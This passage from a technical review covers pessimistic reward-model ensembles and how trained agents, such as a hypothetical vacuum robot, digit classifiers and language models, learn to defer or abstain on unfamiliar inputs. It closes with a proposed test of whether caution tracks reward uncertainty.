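|---|---|---|---|
| Act, according to model 1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Act, according to model 2 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Defer, according to either | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

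An agent that is pessimistic about its policy as a whole compares average rewards. Always acting averages 0 whichever model is right, always deferring averages −0.5, and acting in only one state has a worst-case average of −0.75, so the agent always acts. An agent that is pessimistic in each state looks at A alone and finds that acting could earn −1, so it defers there. It defers in B for the same reason.

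In general, for any policy π and reward models R₁, …, R_k,

min over i of [average over s of R_i(s, π(s))] ≥ average over s of [min over i of R_i(s, π(s))].

On the left, a single model has to serve as the worst case for all states. On the right, the worst model can change from state to state, so the estimate is lower or equal. The difference tends to grow with the number of states, because a model that gives low values to some states often gives high values to others. If each network's errors on 10,000 pictures of clothing were independent, the spread of its average would be a hundredth of its spread on a single picture, and using the worst networks would barely lower the estimate. Yet Mohammedalamen and colleagues found that lowering k/N made the policy ask more even in the all-images condition. Each network's errors were therefore probably correlated across pictures to some extent, with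 some networks giving low scores to guesses about clothing in general.

Whole-policy pessimism is sensible when errors in different states can offset each other, as they can for a machine that sorts thousands of parcels a day. In the example, the agent that defers in both states averages −0.5, when it could have averaged 0 under either model. Per-state pessimism makes sense if only one decision matters, or if success elsewhere can't make up for harm in one state, as a clean kitchen can't make up for a ruined antique rug. A deployed robot also encounters states one at a time and can't optimise over those it hasn't seen yet, so in a new state it can only do the per-state computation.

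This complicates the use of the re-planned action as a standard. Suppose a policy trained with the whole-policy CVaR of Brown and colleagues asked for help on 29% of the clothing. It might be optimal for its own objective and still seem, next to the per-image figure of 89%, to have missed most of the cases that called for caution. The shortfall would then come from the choice of objective, and more training would not remove it.

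Pessimism can also weaken when an agent can choose randomly between actions. Suppose half the networks classify an image as a 3 with certainty and half as an 8. Either guess could earn 0, so an agent that considers the worst case for each action separately asks for help and earns 0.25. But tossing a coin between 3 and 8 has an expected reward of 0.5 under every network, so *k*-of-*N* optimisation, which evaluates the action probabilities together, selects the coin toss. If the networks were split equally among several labels, it would select asking for help only when there were more than four labels. The coin toss will still be wrong half the time if one of the two labels is right. Getting a single careful action in each state requires ruling out such mixtures or scoring each action by itself.

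### Caution without an obvious safe action

In the digit task, a programmer could get the same behaviour with a novelty detector and a rule to ask for help whenever it fires. Mohammedalamen and colleagues designed their next tasks so that this wouldn't work. In one, the agent has only the ten digit actions. Choosing action a earns a reward of a + 1 if the image shows the digit a, and −(a + 2)/9 if it doesn't. Action 0 earns +1 or about −0.22, while action 9 earns +10 or about −1.22. If the agent has no idea what the image shows, all ten actions have the same expected reward, −0.1. They differ only in how much is at stake, so the careful choice for an unfamiliar image is a low number.

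For images of clothing, the 1-of-20 and 1-of-10 policies chose lower numbers than the less pessimistic policies did, whether the method optimised over all images or one at a time. For letters, the differences were smaller when the method optimised over all images, but the order was the same. For familiar digits, where the right answer is often a high number, the policies still labelled nearly everything correctly.

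Another task restores the help action and adds a signal for whether help is available. If it is, asking earns +0.05, which is better than any wrong label and worse than any right one. If it isn't, asking earns −11/9, as bad as the worst wrong label. When help was available, the pessimistic policies asked for it on novel images much more than the other policies. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose low-numbered actions instead. A fixed rule to ask about every novel image would have earned the largest penalty each time help was unavailable.

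This task also shows that per-state caution can lower performance on familiar inputs. With help available, Mohammedalamen and colleagues report that the per-image 1-of-20 policy asked about 10.4% of the familiar digits and labelled 84.1% of them correctly. The 10-of-10 policy, which has no pessimism, asked about 0.07% and labelled 99.3% correctly. When the method optimised 1-of-20 over all the digits together, the figures were 0.4% and 97.5%. The rate of under 2% on familiar images in the first task therefore doesn't hold in general. Asking loses little reward here compared with a wrong high-numbered label, so a small disagreement among the networks is enough to make the policy ask.

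In the last task, which involves planning, a car drives along a two-lane road on a grid at up to three squares per step but can see only two squares ahead. Its reward is +1 for each square it moves forward, −2 for each square off the road, and minus twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. Obstacles appear only beside the road in the familiar version, but also on the road in the novel version.

The more pessimistic policies drove more slowly in the novel version, hit obstacles less often and hit them at lower speeds. The policies without pessimism nearly always drove at full speed. Mohammedalamen and colleagues explain that no reward network had been trained on a collision on the road, but some of them extended the penalty for collisions beside the road to collisions on it. A pessimistic planner gives weight to those networks, while the average network mostly reflects the clear evidence that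 driving fast on the road earns reward. If every network had treated an obstacle on the road as ordinary tarmac, the car would have had no reason to slow down, so the caution depended on at least some networks generalizing correctly to a case outside their training data.

### No policy had to generalise

In all of these tasks, the method computed the policy on the novel states themselves. It gives each image a separate list of probabilities, so the result for a 7 has no effect on the result for a boot. Mohammedalamen and colleagues describe a setting in which an agent trains, is deployed and then meets unfamiliar situations without further rewards. That is accurate for the reward networks, which are not trained on clothing. But the algorithm that computes the policy takes the clothing images as input and optimises on them for 100 rounds.

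The 89% result therefore measures what an agent does when it can consult its reward ensemble about the boot. It doesn't show what a network trained on digits with a pessimistic objective would do if it saw a boot and had no ensemble to consult. The comparison policy doesn't show this either, since it also runs a reward network on each new image. The contrast between 2% and 89% shows the effect of pessimism when both agents can compute reward predictions for the new image.

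The digit task would be a poor way to teach a policy network to ask for help. The 1-of-20 policy asks about fewer than 2% of the familiar images, so a network trained to copy it would see very few examples of asking. Those examples would presumably be badly written digits, so the network could learn to ask about them without learning to ask about unfamiliar images such as boots.

Mohammedalamen and colleagues call it a critical limitation that their method needs a separate list for every state and must evaluate each policy exactly to find the worst networks. They also assume that the agent knows how the world responds to its actions and is unsure only about rewards. In the driving task, for example, the planner knows the rules by which obstacles appear on the road but doesn't know that hitting them is bad.

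### Plants that the reward models had never seen

In *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026) replaced the list with a neural network. They study an agent that observes its reward only part of the time, like a plant-watering robot whose owner is often out. The robot moves around a 10 × 10 grid. Watering a dry plant earns +1, watering a wet one −1, and spilling water on the floor −0.2. In most experiments, the robot sees its rewards only in the left half of the grid. A reward model learns from that half and predicts the rewards in the right half.

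With ordinary plants on both sides, this worked well. Mohammedalamen and Bowling then put cacti in the right half only. Watering a cactus carried a 1-point penalty that the robot never saw. When trained on the predictions of a single reward model, the robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although they looked different in its input. The reward model had generalized the value of watering plants to cacti.

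For the test of caution, the researchers put plants and cacti on both sides and added five novel kinds of plant on the right. Three on/off features encode the kind of plant: 1, 1, 0 for an ordinary plant and 0, 1, 1 for a cactus. The researchers trained 500 reward models on data from the left half, then trained the robot's policy network on pessimistic predictions. The policy network estimates the long-run value of each action, and the robot takes the action with the highest estimate. The table gives the number of times the robot watered each kind of plant per episode, averaged over 30 runs.

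| | Single reward model | 10-of-10 | 5-of-10 | 1-of-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary plants, right half | 4.13 | 5.45 | 4.83 | 4.77 |
| Novel plant 1, 0, 0 | 4.01 | 1.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Novel plant 1, 1, 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The robot almost never watered the other three novel kinds under any policy. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suggest that it watered the kind coded 1, 0, 0 so often because that code is the exact opposite of the cactus's, which led the reward model to rate it as a "super-plant". They emphasise that the pessimistic policies cut this watering by up to a factor of five.

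Most of that reduction came from averaging the reward models rather than from pessimism. Watering fell from 4.01 with a single reward model to 1.23 with the plain average of ten (10-of-10), and then to 0.75 with 1-of-10. The single-model figure is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.81 to 8.02. In the cleaner comparison, between 10-of-10 and 1-of-10, pessimism reduced the watering of this novel plant by 39% and of ordinary plants in the same half by about 12%. That is a real difference in the right direction, but much smaller than a factor of five. Mohammedalamen and Bowling report the pessimistic method only for this garden, where the reward models had seen cacti, so it is unclear whether the method would have protected the cacti in the earlier experiment.

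The setup implies that this policy, too, trained on the novel states, so they were new only to the reward models. The robot moves through both halves of the room during training, and wherever it can't observe a reward, the policy network learns from a predicted one. (A comparison method that discards experience without observed rewards does worse.) The published algorithm replaces the plain prediction with the pessimistic one, so the policy network would have received pessimistic scores for watering the novel plants.

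The follow-up therefore shows that a network's weights can store the careful choice, so the robot could later make that choice without the ensemble. Testing the policy on plants that were new to it as well would have required leaving some of the novel kinds out of its training.

### Pessimism recomputed at every step

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, analyse an idealised agent that never relies on a stored policy. It is uncertain about the whole world, rewards included. It has a list of possible *world-models*, each of which predicts observations and rewards for any course of action, and a belief about how likely each one is. The list can be infinite. The agent can also defer to a mentor, who then chooses the action. At every step it does the following:

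1. Update its beliefs with the latest observation and reward.
2. Take the most probable world-models, in order, until together they hold more than a share β of its belief.
3. Find the policy with the highest worst-case value among those models. Call this value Y.
4. Draw one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour at random from its beliefs, and calculate how well the mentor would do in that world. Call this X.
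5. Defer if X exceeds Y by more than a random positive margin, or if Y is 0. Otherwise, follow the policy from step 3.

The agent's chance of deferring here depends on the state because Y does. Cohen and Hutter suggest a random number between 0 and 2 as one possible margin. Suppose X is 0.6. In a familiar state, where the leading world-models nearly agree, Y might be 0.58, and the agent has a 1% chance of deferring. If the models disagree about the results of its actions, Y might drop to 0.2, and the chance rises to 20%. If every action leads to disaster in at least one leading model, Y is 0 and the agent always defers.

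Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run this agent does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their safety result is that, for any event that has never happened and is within a certain class of computational complexity, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause it, even if nobody has described the event to the agent or knows how to.

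The proof uses an altered copy of the true world-model in which all rewards are zero forever once the event happens. Until then, the two models make the same predictions, so the ratio of the agent's belief in the altered model to its belief in the true one stays fixed at c. If β is high enough, the agent always keeps the altered model among those it considers. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks another action or defers.

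The probability that this protection holds throughout the agent's life is at least 1 − (1 − β)/(c·w), where w is the initial belief in the true model. With w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, a 99% guarantee requires β = 0.99999. The agent then has to plan against nearly everything it considers possible, and Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the computation is intractable except for very simple sets of models. The theorem also assumes that the true model is among those the agent considers. The protection applies to good events as well as bad ones, so the agent will also avoid an unprecedented success unless the mentor brings it about.

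Even with unlimited computing power, the vacuum robot couldn't simply copy this agent, because the agent sees a reward after every step and the robot doesn't. The two-state example shows why that matters. Suppose a robot meets state A and then state B, and in each state is pessimistic about its total reward from then on. In A it plans to act both times, which is worth 0 under either model, so it acts. In B, only B is left to plan for and acting could earn −1, so it defers. If model 2 is right, the total is −1.5, worse than acting twice (0) or deferring twice (−1). An agent that sees its reward in A avoids the −1.5 because it then knows which model is right and can choose correctly in B, so its worst-case total is 0. A robot that doesn't see rewards can also avoid the −1.5 by being pessimistic about each state separately from the start, but it then defers both times and gets −1 for certain.

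## What a trained network does by default with unfamiliar inputs

A deployed policy without an ensemble still has to output something when the camera shows an unfamiliar object, such as a tasselled rug. If networks tend towards one output in unfamiliar states, and that output happens to be careful, the robot will act carefully without estimating uncertainty. There is evidence that networks often do tend towards one output, and that developers can partly choose which.

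### The best constant answer

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, compare a network's predictions with the best it could do without looking at its input. If the network had to give the same output f to every training example, the best choice would be

f* = the f that minimises (1/N) · Σ L(f, yᵢ),

where y₁, …, y_N are the correct answers in the training data and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They call f* the *optimal constant solution*, and its value depends on the loss:

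- **Squared error**, for predicting a number, gives the average of the training answers.
- **Cross-entropy**, the usual loss for classifiers, gives the class frequencies, so each of ten equally common classes gets a probability of 10%.
- **Gaussian log-likelihood**, for predicting a number together with a spread, gives the mean and spread of all the training answers. This spread is usually much wider than the one for any single familiar input.

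They hypothesize that predictions for images, text and other high-dimensional inputs move towards f* as the inputs become less like the training data. They tested this on eight datasets, seven of images and one of Amazon reviews. Some changes to the inputs were artificial, such as added noise or blur, and others were natural, such as a switch from photographs to sketches or from skin images of one country's patients to those of another's.

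Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a new dataset was by training a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data, then averaging the probability the classifier gave to the right answer on new examples. A score of 0.5 means the two are indistinguishable, and 1 means the classifier always succeeds. As the score rose, predictions moved closer to f* under all three losses. With the Gaussian loss, the predicted spread grew, so the drift isn't just all outputs shrinking towards zero.

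The evidence has some weaknesses. The score measures how distinguishable a dataset is from the training data, which is not quite the same as how hard it is. A dataset containing only pictures of black cats would get a high score even if the training data contained many black cats. For the Amazon reviews, Kang and colleagues kept only the new reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone may have moved the predictions towards the constant.

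### Why the bias terms take over

Each layer of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a fixed vector, the *bias terms*. Kang and colleagues found that a trained network's weights respond strongly to only a few directions in feature space, mostly those that the training data occupy. Part of an unfamiliar image's features lies in other directions, and the multiplication shrinks that part. The shrinkage builds up from layer to layer until little that depends on the image remains and the bias terms largely determine the output. When the researchers set all the features at a late layer to zero, the network's output was close to f*.

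They observed this with rotated digits and noisy colour photographs, and saw similar patterns in a larger network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They also proved a version of the shrinkage for simplified networks that sort inputs into two classes. In those networks, the final bias term is proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the training examples closest to the decision boundary. This term therefore matches the best constant only if those examples have about the same balance of labels as the whole training set.

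Later work supports parts of this explanation without repeating the experiments. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that networks trained on everyday objects produce smaller features for photographs of house numbers. In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) prove that, late in training, the average feature vector of a class missing from the current training data is multiplied by 1 − ηw at every update, where η is the learning rate and w is the *weight decay*, a setting that pulls all the weights towards zero. With η = 0.1 and w = 0.0001, 100,000 updates would shrink the vector to 37% of its original size. Without weight decay, the vector doesn't change. Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, though, because Kang and colleagues saw predictions drift on three datasets where they used none.

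Other results suggest the opposite. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that for a common type of network, in the limit of infinite width, some training sets lead to outputs that grow without bound far from the data. In their tests with a single number as input, ordinary networks continued the trend at the edge of the data in a straight line. Adding one layer normalisation, which rescales the features to a standard size, kept the output bounded, but a bounded output isn't necessarily the best constant. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) likewise finds that networks with certain smooth units level off at a constant that depends heavily on the training data, but doesn't show that this constant is a good one.

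These results can probably all be true. A single number outside the training range is either too large or too small, and a larger number produces larger features. An image can be unfamiliar in thousands of other ways, many of which the weights barely respond to. If so, a camera image much brighter than any in training might push the robot's outputs to extremes, while a strange pattern in normal light would move them towards the constant. The second case may be harder to notice because the outputs would stay within their usual range.

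### Making abstention the default

Kang and colleagues turned the drift into a way of designing cautious agents. Their agent looks at an image and either names one of ten classes or abstains. It earns +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A network trained with squared error predicts the reward for each option, and the agent takes the option with the highest prediction. If the classes are equally common, the best constant prediction for naming any particular class is

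0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5,

while the best constant for abstaining is 0. So an agent whose predictions have drifted all the way to their constants will abstain. On a familiar image it expects nearly +1 for the right class and names it.

An ordinary classifier lacks this protection. It learns to predict the correct class, and "abstain" is never the correct class, so the constant prediction that best fits its training data gives abstaining a probability of zero. The classifier therefore keeps guessing even as its predictions drift toward that constant.

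The researchers compared the two designs on four image datasets, training each network five times. Two of the datasets have 17 and 26 classes. If those classes are equally common, the constant for a guess is about −3.7 and −3.8 respectively, so abstaining is just as clearly the default. The reward predictor abstained more often as the images became less familiar, while the classifier almost never abstained. Both earned similar rewards on familiar images, but the reward predictor earned more than the classifier as the images changed. A third agent had an unfair advantage because it recalibrated its confidence on the unfamiliar images themselves. It guessed only when a guess had a higher expected reward than abstaining, which with these rewards means a confidence above 80%. The reward predictor did worse than this agent, but the difference was small compared with its lead over the classifier.

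Kang and colleagues also report two cases in which predictions moved away from the constant. In one, digits altered to mislead the network produced larger features than normal digits did. In the other, a network that estimated ages from photographs gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise. They suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs did move the predictions towards the constant, so the kind of unfamiliarity matters as well as the amount.

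This agent still runs a reward network on every new image, but it needs only one and never measures disagreement between networks. The study does not establish whether a separately trained policy network would drift in the same way. It suggests further research on decisions over several steps and on policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy directly towards actions that earned high rewards.

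### Defaults in language models

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the idea to a pretrained language model, Llama 2 7B, and also tested policy-gradient training. They argue that a pretrained model has a different default. Its features already link questions on familiar subjects to their answers, so fine-tuning can fit each of those examples individually. Unfamiliar questions lack those links, so the easiest way to reduce the loss on them is a "blind guess", the single response that does best on average across all the unfamiliar examples. The formula for this guess is the same as for f*, except that it sums over only the unfamiliar examples.

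One experiment used trivia questions. The researchers asked the pretrained model each question 12 times and counted it as unfamiliar if more than six answers were wrong. They then fine-tuned three models:

| Labels in the fine-tuning data | Response as test questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| The true answer to every question | More wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, true answers for the rest | More "I don't know" |
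| As many "I don't know" labels, but spread without regard to familiarity | No change in how often it answered "I don't know" |

The second and third models saw the same number of examples of caution, but only the second learned when to be cautious, while the third clearly showed fixed caution.

In the policy-gradient experiments, a correct answer scored +2 and a wrong one −3. On questions with four options, a random guess therefore had an expected score of 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × (−3) = −1.75. When abstaining scored −3, guessing was the better choice for a model that didn't know the answer, and the model guessed more as questions became less familiar. It abstained more on unfamiliar questions when abstaining scored 0. A policy can therefore store this kind of caution in its weights and apply it to new questions without a reward model.

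However, the conditions were favourable. Before this training began, the researchers had taught the model to abstain on about half of the multiple-choice questions and 40% of the trivia questions, so it had plenty of chances to learn when abstaining increased its reward. The rewards came from known answers, so the uncertainty was about facts and not about the reward. The test questions covered subjects the model knew little about, but they came from the same source as the training questions and weren't a new kind of task.

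A default learned from one kind of unfamiliar question may not carry over to another. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on unfamiliar facts, which appeared in one of four question types at a time. Each time, the model's score on that type fell by at least half, while its scores on the other three fell by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The experiment studied wrong answers rather than abstaining, but a habit of saying "I don't know" might also be limited to the type of question it was learned on.

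#### Reward models with a low default

Kang and colleagues also used the idea to make a reward model pessimistic without an ensemble, so that it would give low scores to claims it can't check. They generated biographies and plot summaries with Llama 2, scored the facts in them at +2 if true and −3 if false, and trained a reward model based on Llama 2 on these scores. Most of what Llama 2 writes about an unfamiliar subject is false, so most of the unfamiliar examples had low scores, and a low score became the reward model's default. They compared it with a standard reward model trained on texts by GPT-3.5, which included true statements about facts unfamiliar to Llama 2. The standard model learned to give high scores to claims it couldn't check.

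The table shows the average share of facts that were true in texts by three versions of the policy.

| | Supervised fine-tuning only | Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The two policies trained by reinforcement learning produced about the same number of true facts, so the improvement came from making fewer false claims. On less familiar titles, the policy trained with the conservative model gave less detail. This is some of the best evidence that pessimism in the reward can become state-dependent caution in the policy, at least for new prompts of the kind used in training. But the comparison doesn't isolate pessimism, because the conservative model trained on texts much like those it later scored and so may also have been more accurate.

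### Why the digit network rarely asked for help

In the digit task of the previous section, asking for help always earns 0.25, while naming the same digit for every image would earn about 0.1, so the best constant answer is to ask for help. If a network's predictions for clothing had drifted all the way to their constants, the policy that takes the highest prediction would have asked for help on every picture, but it asked on fewer than 2%. No experiment has compared the two tasks directly, so any explanation of the difference is an inference from separate studies.

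The rewards probably account for much of it. On a familiar digit, the network predicts a reward of about 1 for the right label. That prediction should fall towards 0.1 as the image becomes less familiar, but it must fall 83% of the way before asking for help has a higher predicted reward. In the task with a penalty of −4, the prediction falls from 1 towards −3.5, and abstaining has a higher predicted reward after only 22% of the fall. Guessing therefore has the higher expected reward when confidence is above 25% in the digit task and above 80% in the other.

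Mohammedalamen and colleagues' own explanation is that only one of the ten digits has to look promising for the agent to overlook the help action. Suppose, for example, that the ten predictions for a picture of clothing have, on average, drifted all the way to 0.1, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.33. The highest of the ten then exceeds 0.25 about 98% of the time, so the agent asks for help on only 2% of the pictures. Rewards in the other task cover a range five times as wide, but even with errors five times as large, around an average of −3.5, the agent would still abstain 84% of the time. So the low figure for clothing doesn't rule out the drift.

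It may also have been weaker. The digit networks used no weight decay, whereas Kang and colleagues used 0.01 in their digit experiments. Pictures of clothing also tend to have more bright pixels than handwritten digits, which could make the features larger, and some shapes may resemble digits. One test would be to retrain the digit network with a penalty of −4 for wrong labels and change nothing else. If it then asked about most of the clothing, the rewards would be the main reason. Measuring its features would show directly whether they shrink.

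In the version of the digit task without a help action, a default can't replace pessimism even when the drift is complete. All the labels have the same average reward, so the low-stakes labels that the pessimistic policies chose are no better as a constant output than any other label.

### What the vacuum robot would do

The penalty of −4 makes abstention the default because no single guess is right for more than a tenth of the images. For the vacuum robot, however, one action suits nearly all of the training floors. In the worked example, gentle vacuuming scores 0.5 on ordinary floors and −0.3 on uncertain ones, while calling the owner always scores 0.25. If a share q of the training floors is uncertain, always vacuuming gently averages 0.5 − 0.8q, so always calling the owner scores better only when q is above 31%. With one uncertain floor in ten, a robot that drifts towards its best constant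 action will vacuum gently over anything unfamiliar enough, even though it was trained with a pessimistic objective and had learned to call the owner on uncertain floors.

A pretrained policy might do better. If its default depends only on the unfamiliar floors in training, and these are also the uncertain ones, calling the owner scores 0.25 and vacuuming gently scores −0.3, however rare such floors are. The developers could then make the robot careful by including some unfamiliar floors in training and letting it call the owner about them. But nobody has shown that the language-model result holds for a robot that acts over many steps.

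The same drift could affect the reward models. Five networks trained on the same data have roughly the same best constant, so in a very unfamiliar state their scores might converge and the ensemble would show little uncertainty. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a mathematical curve, where network ensembles were confident and wrong far from their training data. The digit networks still disagreed enough about clothing for the most pessimistic policy to ask about 89% of the pictures.

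Even a well-chosen default responds to how strange the input looks to the policy, which can differ from how uncertain the reward is. The robot may have driven over tasselled rugs thousands of times in training while the owner's clips never showed one. The rug would then produce normal features and the default would have no effect, although the reward models would disagree about it. A familiar cue in a new setting can also keep the features large, as with some game-playing agents that confidently follow such a cue to the wrong place. Conversely, an ordinary floor under coloured party lights could trigger an unnecessary call. And if two rugs are both strange enough to trigger the default, the robot will call about both, even if the five reward models would agree that one is safe to vacuum.

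## How to test whether caution depends on the state

When the vacuum robot calls its owner about a tasselled rug, the call alone doesn't show whether the robot responded to the uncertain reward, to an unfamiliar pattern or to poor lighting. A useful test has to vary these separately. It could go like this:

1. Run the reward ensemble on the chosen novel states and confirm that the reward models disagree there.
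2. Build four sets of states: familiar and easy, familiar and hard, novel with an uncertain reward, and novel in appearance only.
3. Compute the re-planned action for every state.
4. Plot how often the trained policy defers, or takes some other cautious action, against the ensemble's disagreement.
5. Measure how much the policy loses in each set compared with the re-planned action.

Researchers have published versions of most of these steps, but no study seems to have combined them for a policy trained against a reward ensemble. The full procedure and two of its controls, the shuffled and constant penalties, are therefore proposals.

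### Checking the ensemble first

If the reward models assign similar rewards to vacuuming the rug, a policy that keeps vacuuming is doing what re-planning with the ensemble would produce, and the test can't detect a policy failure. The models therefore have to disagree more in the novel states than in familiar ones, and by enough to change the re-planned action.

Raw scores can exaggerate the disagreement between reward models because each model's scores include an arbitrary constant. As *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out for groups of AI judges, such offsets don't affect which candidate wins. Suppose five models score vacuuming at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each scores calling the owner 0.5 lower. The scores for each action vary widely, but the difference between the two actions is the same in all five models. A safer measure of disagreement is how much that difference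 varies across models.

Reward models disagree more on unfamiliar data when they have separate training histories, as Eisenstein and colleagues found for different pretraining runs. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) reports a similar result for models that predict text, where copies that split off late in training disagree less than copies trained separately from the start.

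Even separate training leaves errors that all the models share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues divide the average model's avoidable error into two parts:

L̄ − E = [L̄ − L(pool)] + [L(pool) − E],

where L̄ is the models' average loss, L(pool) is the loss of their combined prediction, and E is the lowest loss any model could reach. The first bracket shows up as disagreement. The second, the error that remains after pooling, is invisible to anyone who looks only at disagreement. For a model family called Delphi, their fitted curves imply that a tenfold increase in size cuts the visible part by about 37% and the invisible part by about 53%. Disagreement may thus become a better guide as models grow, although the split depends on an uncertain estimate of E and the study did not cover reward models.

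Finding shared errors requires getting real feedback on some of the novel states and checking whether the ensemble is more wrong where it disagrees more. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) compared disagreement with error for five networks that predict the results of an agent's actions. The rank correlation was 0.68 in situations like those a task-trained policy produces, but only 0.03 in situations produced by random actions. An ensemble's disagreement can therefore track its error on mildly unfamiliar rugs without doing so on very strange ones.

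### Four sets of states

| Set | Example for the vacuum robot | Disagreement among reward models | Re-planned action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and easy | Bare floorboards | Low | Vacuum gently |
| Familiar and hard | A floor strewn with cables, which many of the clips show | Low | Vacuum gently |
| Novel, uncertain reward | The tasselled rug | High | Call the owner |
| Novel in appearance only | The same floorboards under coloured party lights | Low | Vacuum gently |

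The familiar but hard states help distinguish a reaction to difficulty from a reaction to uncertainty about the reward. The robot may struggle to steer around cables, but the clips leave no doubt that the owner wants it to. If it calls about these floors as often as about the rug, it is probably reacting to difficulty.

The idea of a set that is novel only in appearance comes from image recognition. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) describes unfamiliar images along two axes: *semantic shift*, where new categories appear, and *covariate shift*, where the categories stay the same but other features change. In a test of caution, the relevant change is in the right action, so a state should go into the appearance-only set only after checks against the reward models and with the owner both show that the right action hasn't changed.

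Selby and Staley (2022), in *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, trained a policy to play the video game Breakout on a black background and then made the background grey. They treat any unfamiliar state as unsafe and switch the policy off when the background changes. In a test of reward uncertainty, switching off would count as a false alarm, since the aim of the game is the same on grey. Switching off might still be wise if the policy plays badly on grey, so it is worth recording how well the policy performs in this set when it doesn't defer.

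Without this set, a reaction to strange lighting could easily be mistaken for a reaction to uncertainty. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that modern novelty detectors were better at flagging familiar categories in a changed style than new categories, even when both sets were about equally far from the training images. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that a simple statistical model of low-level image features could detect changed appearance almost perfectly. The two novel sets should therefore differ from the training states by similar amounts in colour, brightness and texture.

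### Plotting caution against disagreement

For each state, the tester records the ensemble's disagreement, the re-planned action and the trained policy's action, then plots the deferral rate against the level of disagreement. The line is flat if caution is fixed and rises if caution depends on the state. If the task has no way to defer, the tester can plot another cautious choice, such as the low-numbered labels or lower driving speeds in Mohammedalamen and colleagues' experiments.

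A rising line could still be due to difficulty or appearance. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, dealt with a similar problem. They asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions about facts and took the probability it gave to its chosen answer, after calibration, as its confidence. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain, and fitted

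P(abstain) = σ(β₀ + β_C · confidence + β_D · difficulty),

where difficulty was measured by how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs. A larger version of the regression included the question's wording and how easily relevant knowledge could be retrieved. The effect of confidence was about ten times that of any other predictor. An increase of 0.1 in confidence lowered the probability of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Confidence was far from the whole explanation, though, since on its own it gave a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit that is 0 for a useless predictor) of only 0.106.

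To test a policy's response to reward uncertainty, the ensemble's disagreement can replace confidence:

P(defer) = σ(b₀ + b₁ · disagreement + b₂ · unfamiliarity + b₃ · difficulty).

Unfamiliarity means how strange the input looks, measured, for example, by a novelty detector's score. A positive b₁ means that, among states that look equally strange and are equally difficult, the policy defers more where the reward models disagree more. Without the appearance-only set, disagreement and unfamiliarity would rise together, and the regression could not separate their effects. A further check is to fit the regression to the uncertain novel states alone. A policy that has only learned to tell rugs from floorboards could produce a positive b₁ across all four sets, but it would defer equally often whether the reward models disagreed slightly or sharply about a rug.

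### Measuring the loss

A rising line shows that caution varies, but the policy may still defer far too rarely. The average of G(s), the gap between the re-planned action and the policy's own, measures how much worse the policy's actions are by the pessimistic standard. This average should be calculated separately for each set, since a good result on floorboards could hide a poor one on rugs.

If true rewards are available for the test states, they allow a second comparison. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, studied agents that can hand control to an expert in 19 environments, including mazes, video games and robot tasks. To estimate how well such an agent could do, they trained an "oracle" directly in the test environment, with the expert present. No real agent would have that advantage, but the oracle gives an approximate upper limit. With all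 values in true reward, the shortfall splits into two parts:

oracle − policy = (oracle − re-planned) + (re-planned − policy).

A large gap between the oracle and the re-planned action suggests a poor ensemble or too much pessimism. A large gap between the re-planned action and the policy means the ensemble contained useful information that the policy didn't use. This second gap can also be negative, if the policy has learned something the ensemble lacks.

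### Two policies with the same deferral rate

Suppose half the test states are novel. Acting is worth 0.9 in familiar states and −1 in novel ones, and deferring is worth 0.25 in both. The re-planned action is to act in familiar states and defer in novel ones.

| Policy | Familiar states | Novel states | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never defers | 0.9 | −1 | −0.05 |
| Defers on 20% of both | 0.77 | −0.75 | 0.01 |
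| Defers on 5% of familiar and 35% of novel states | 0.8675 | −0.5625 | 0.1525 |
| Takes the re-planned action | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.575 |

The two policies in the middle rows both defer on 20% of all states, so the difference of 0.1425 between them comes entirely from where they defer. More generally, if d is the overall deferral rate and t is half the difference between the rates in novel and familiar states, the average value is

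−0.05 + 0.3d + 0.95t.

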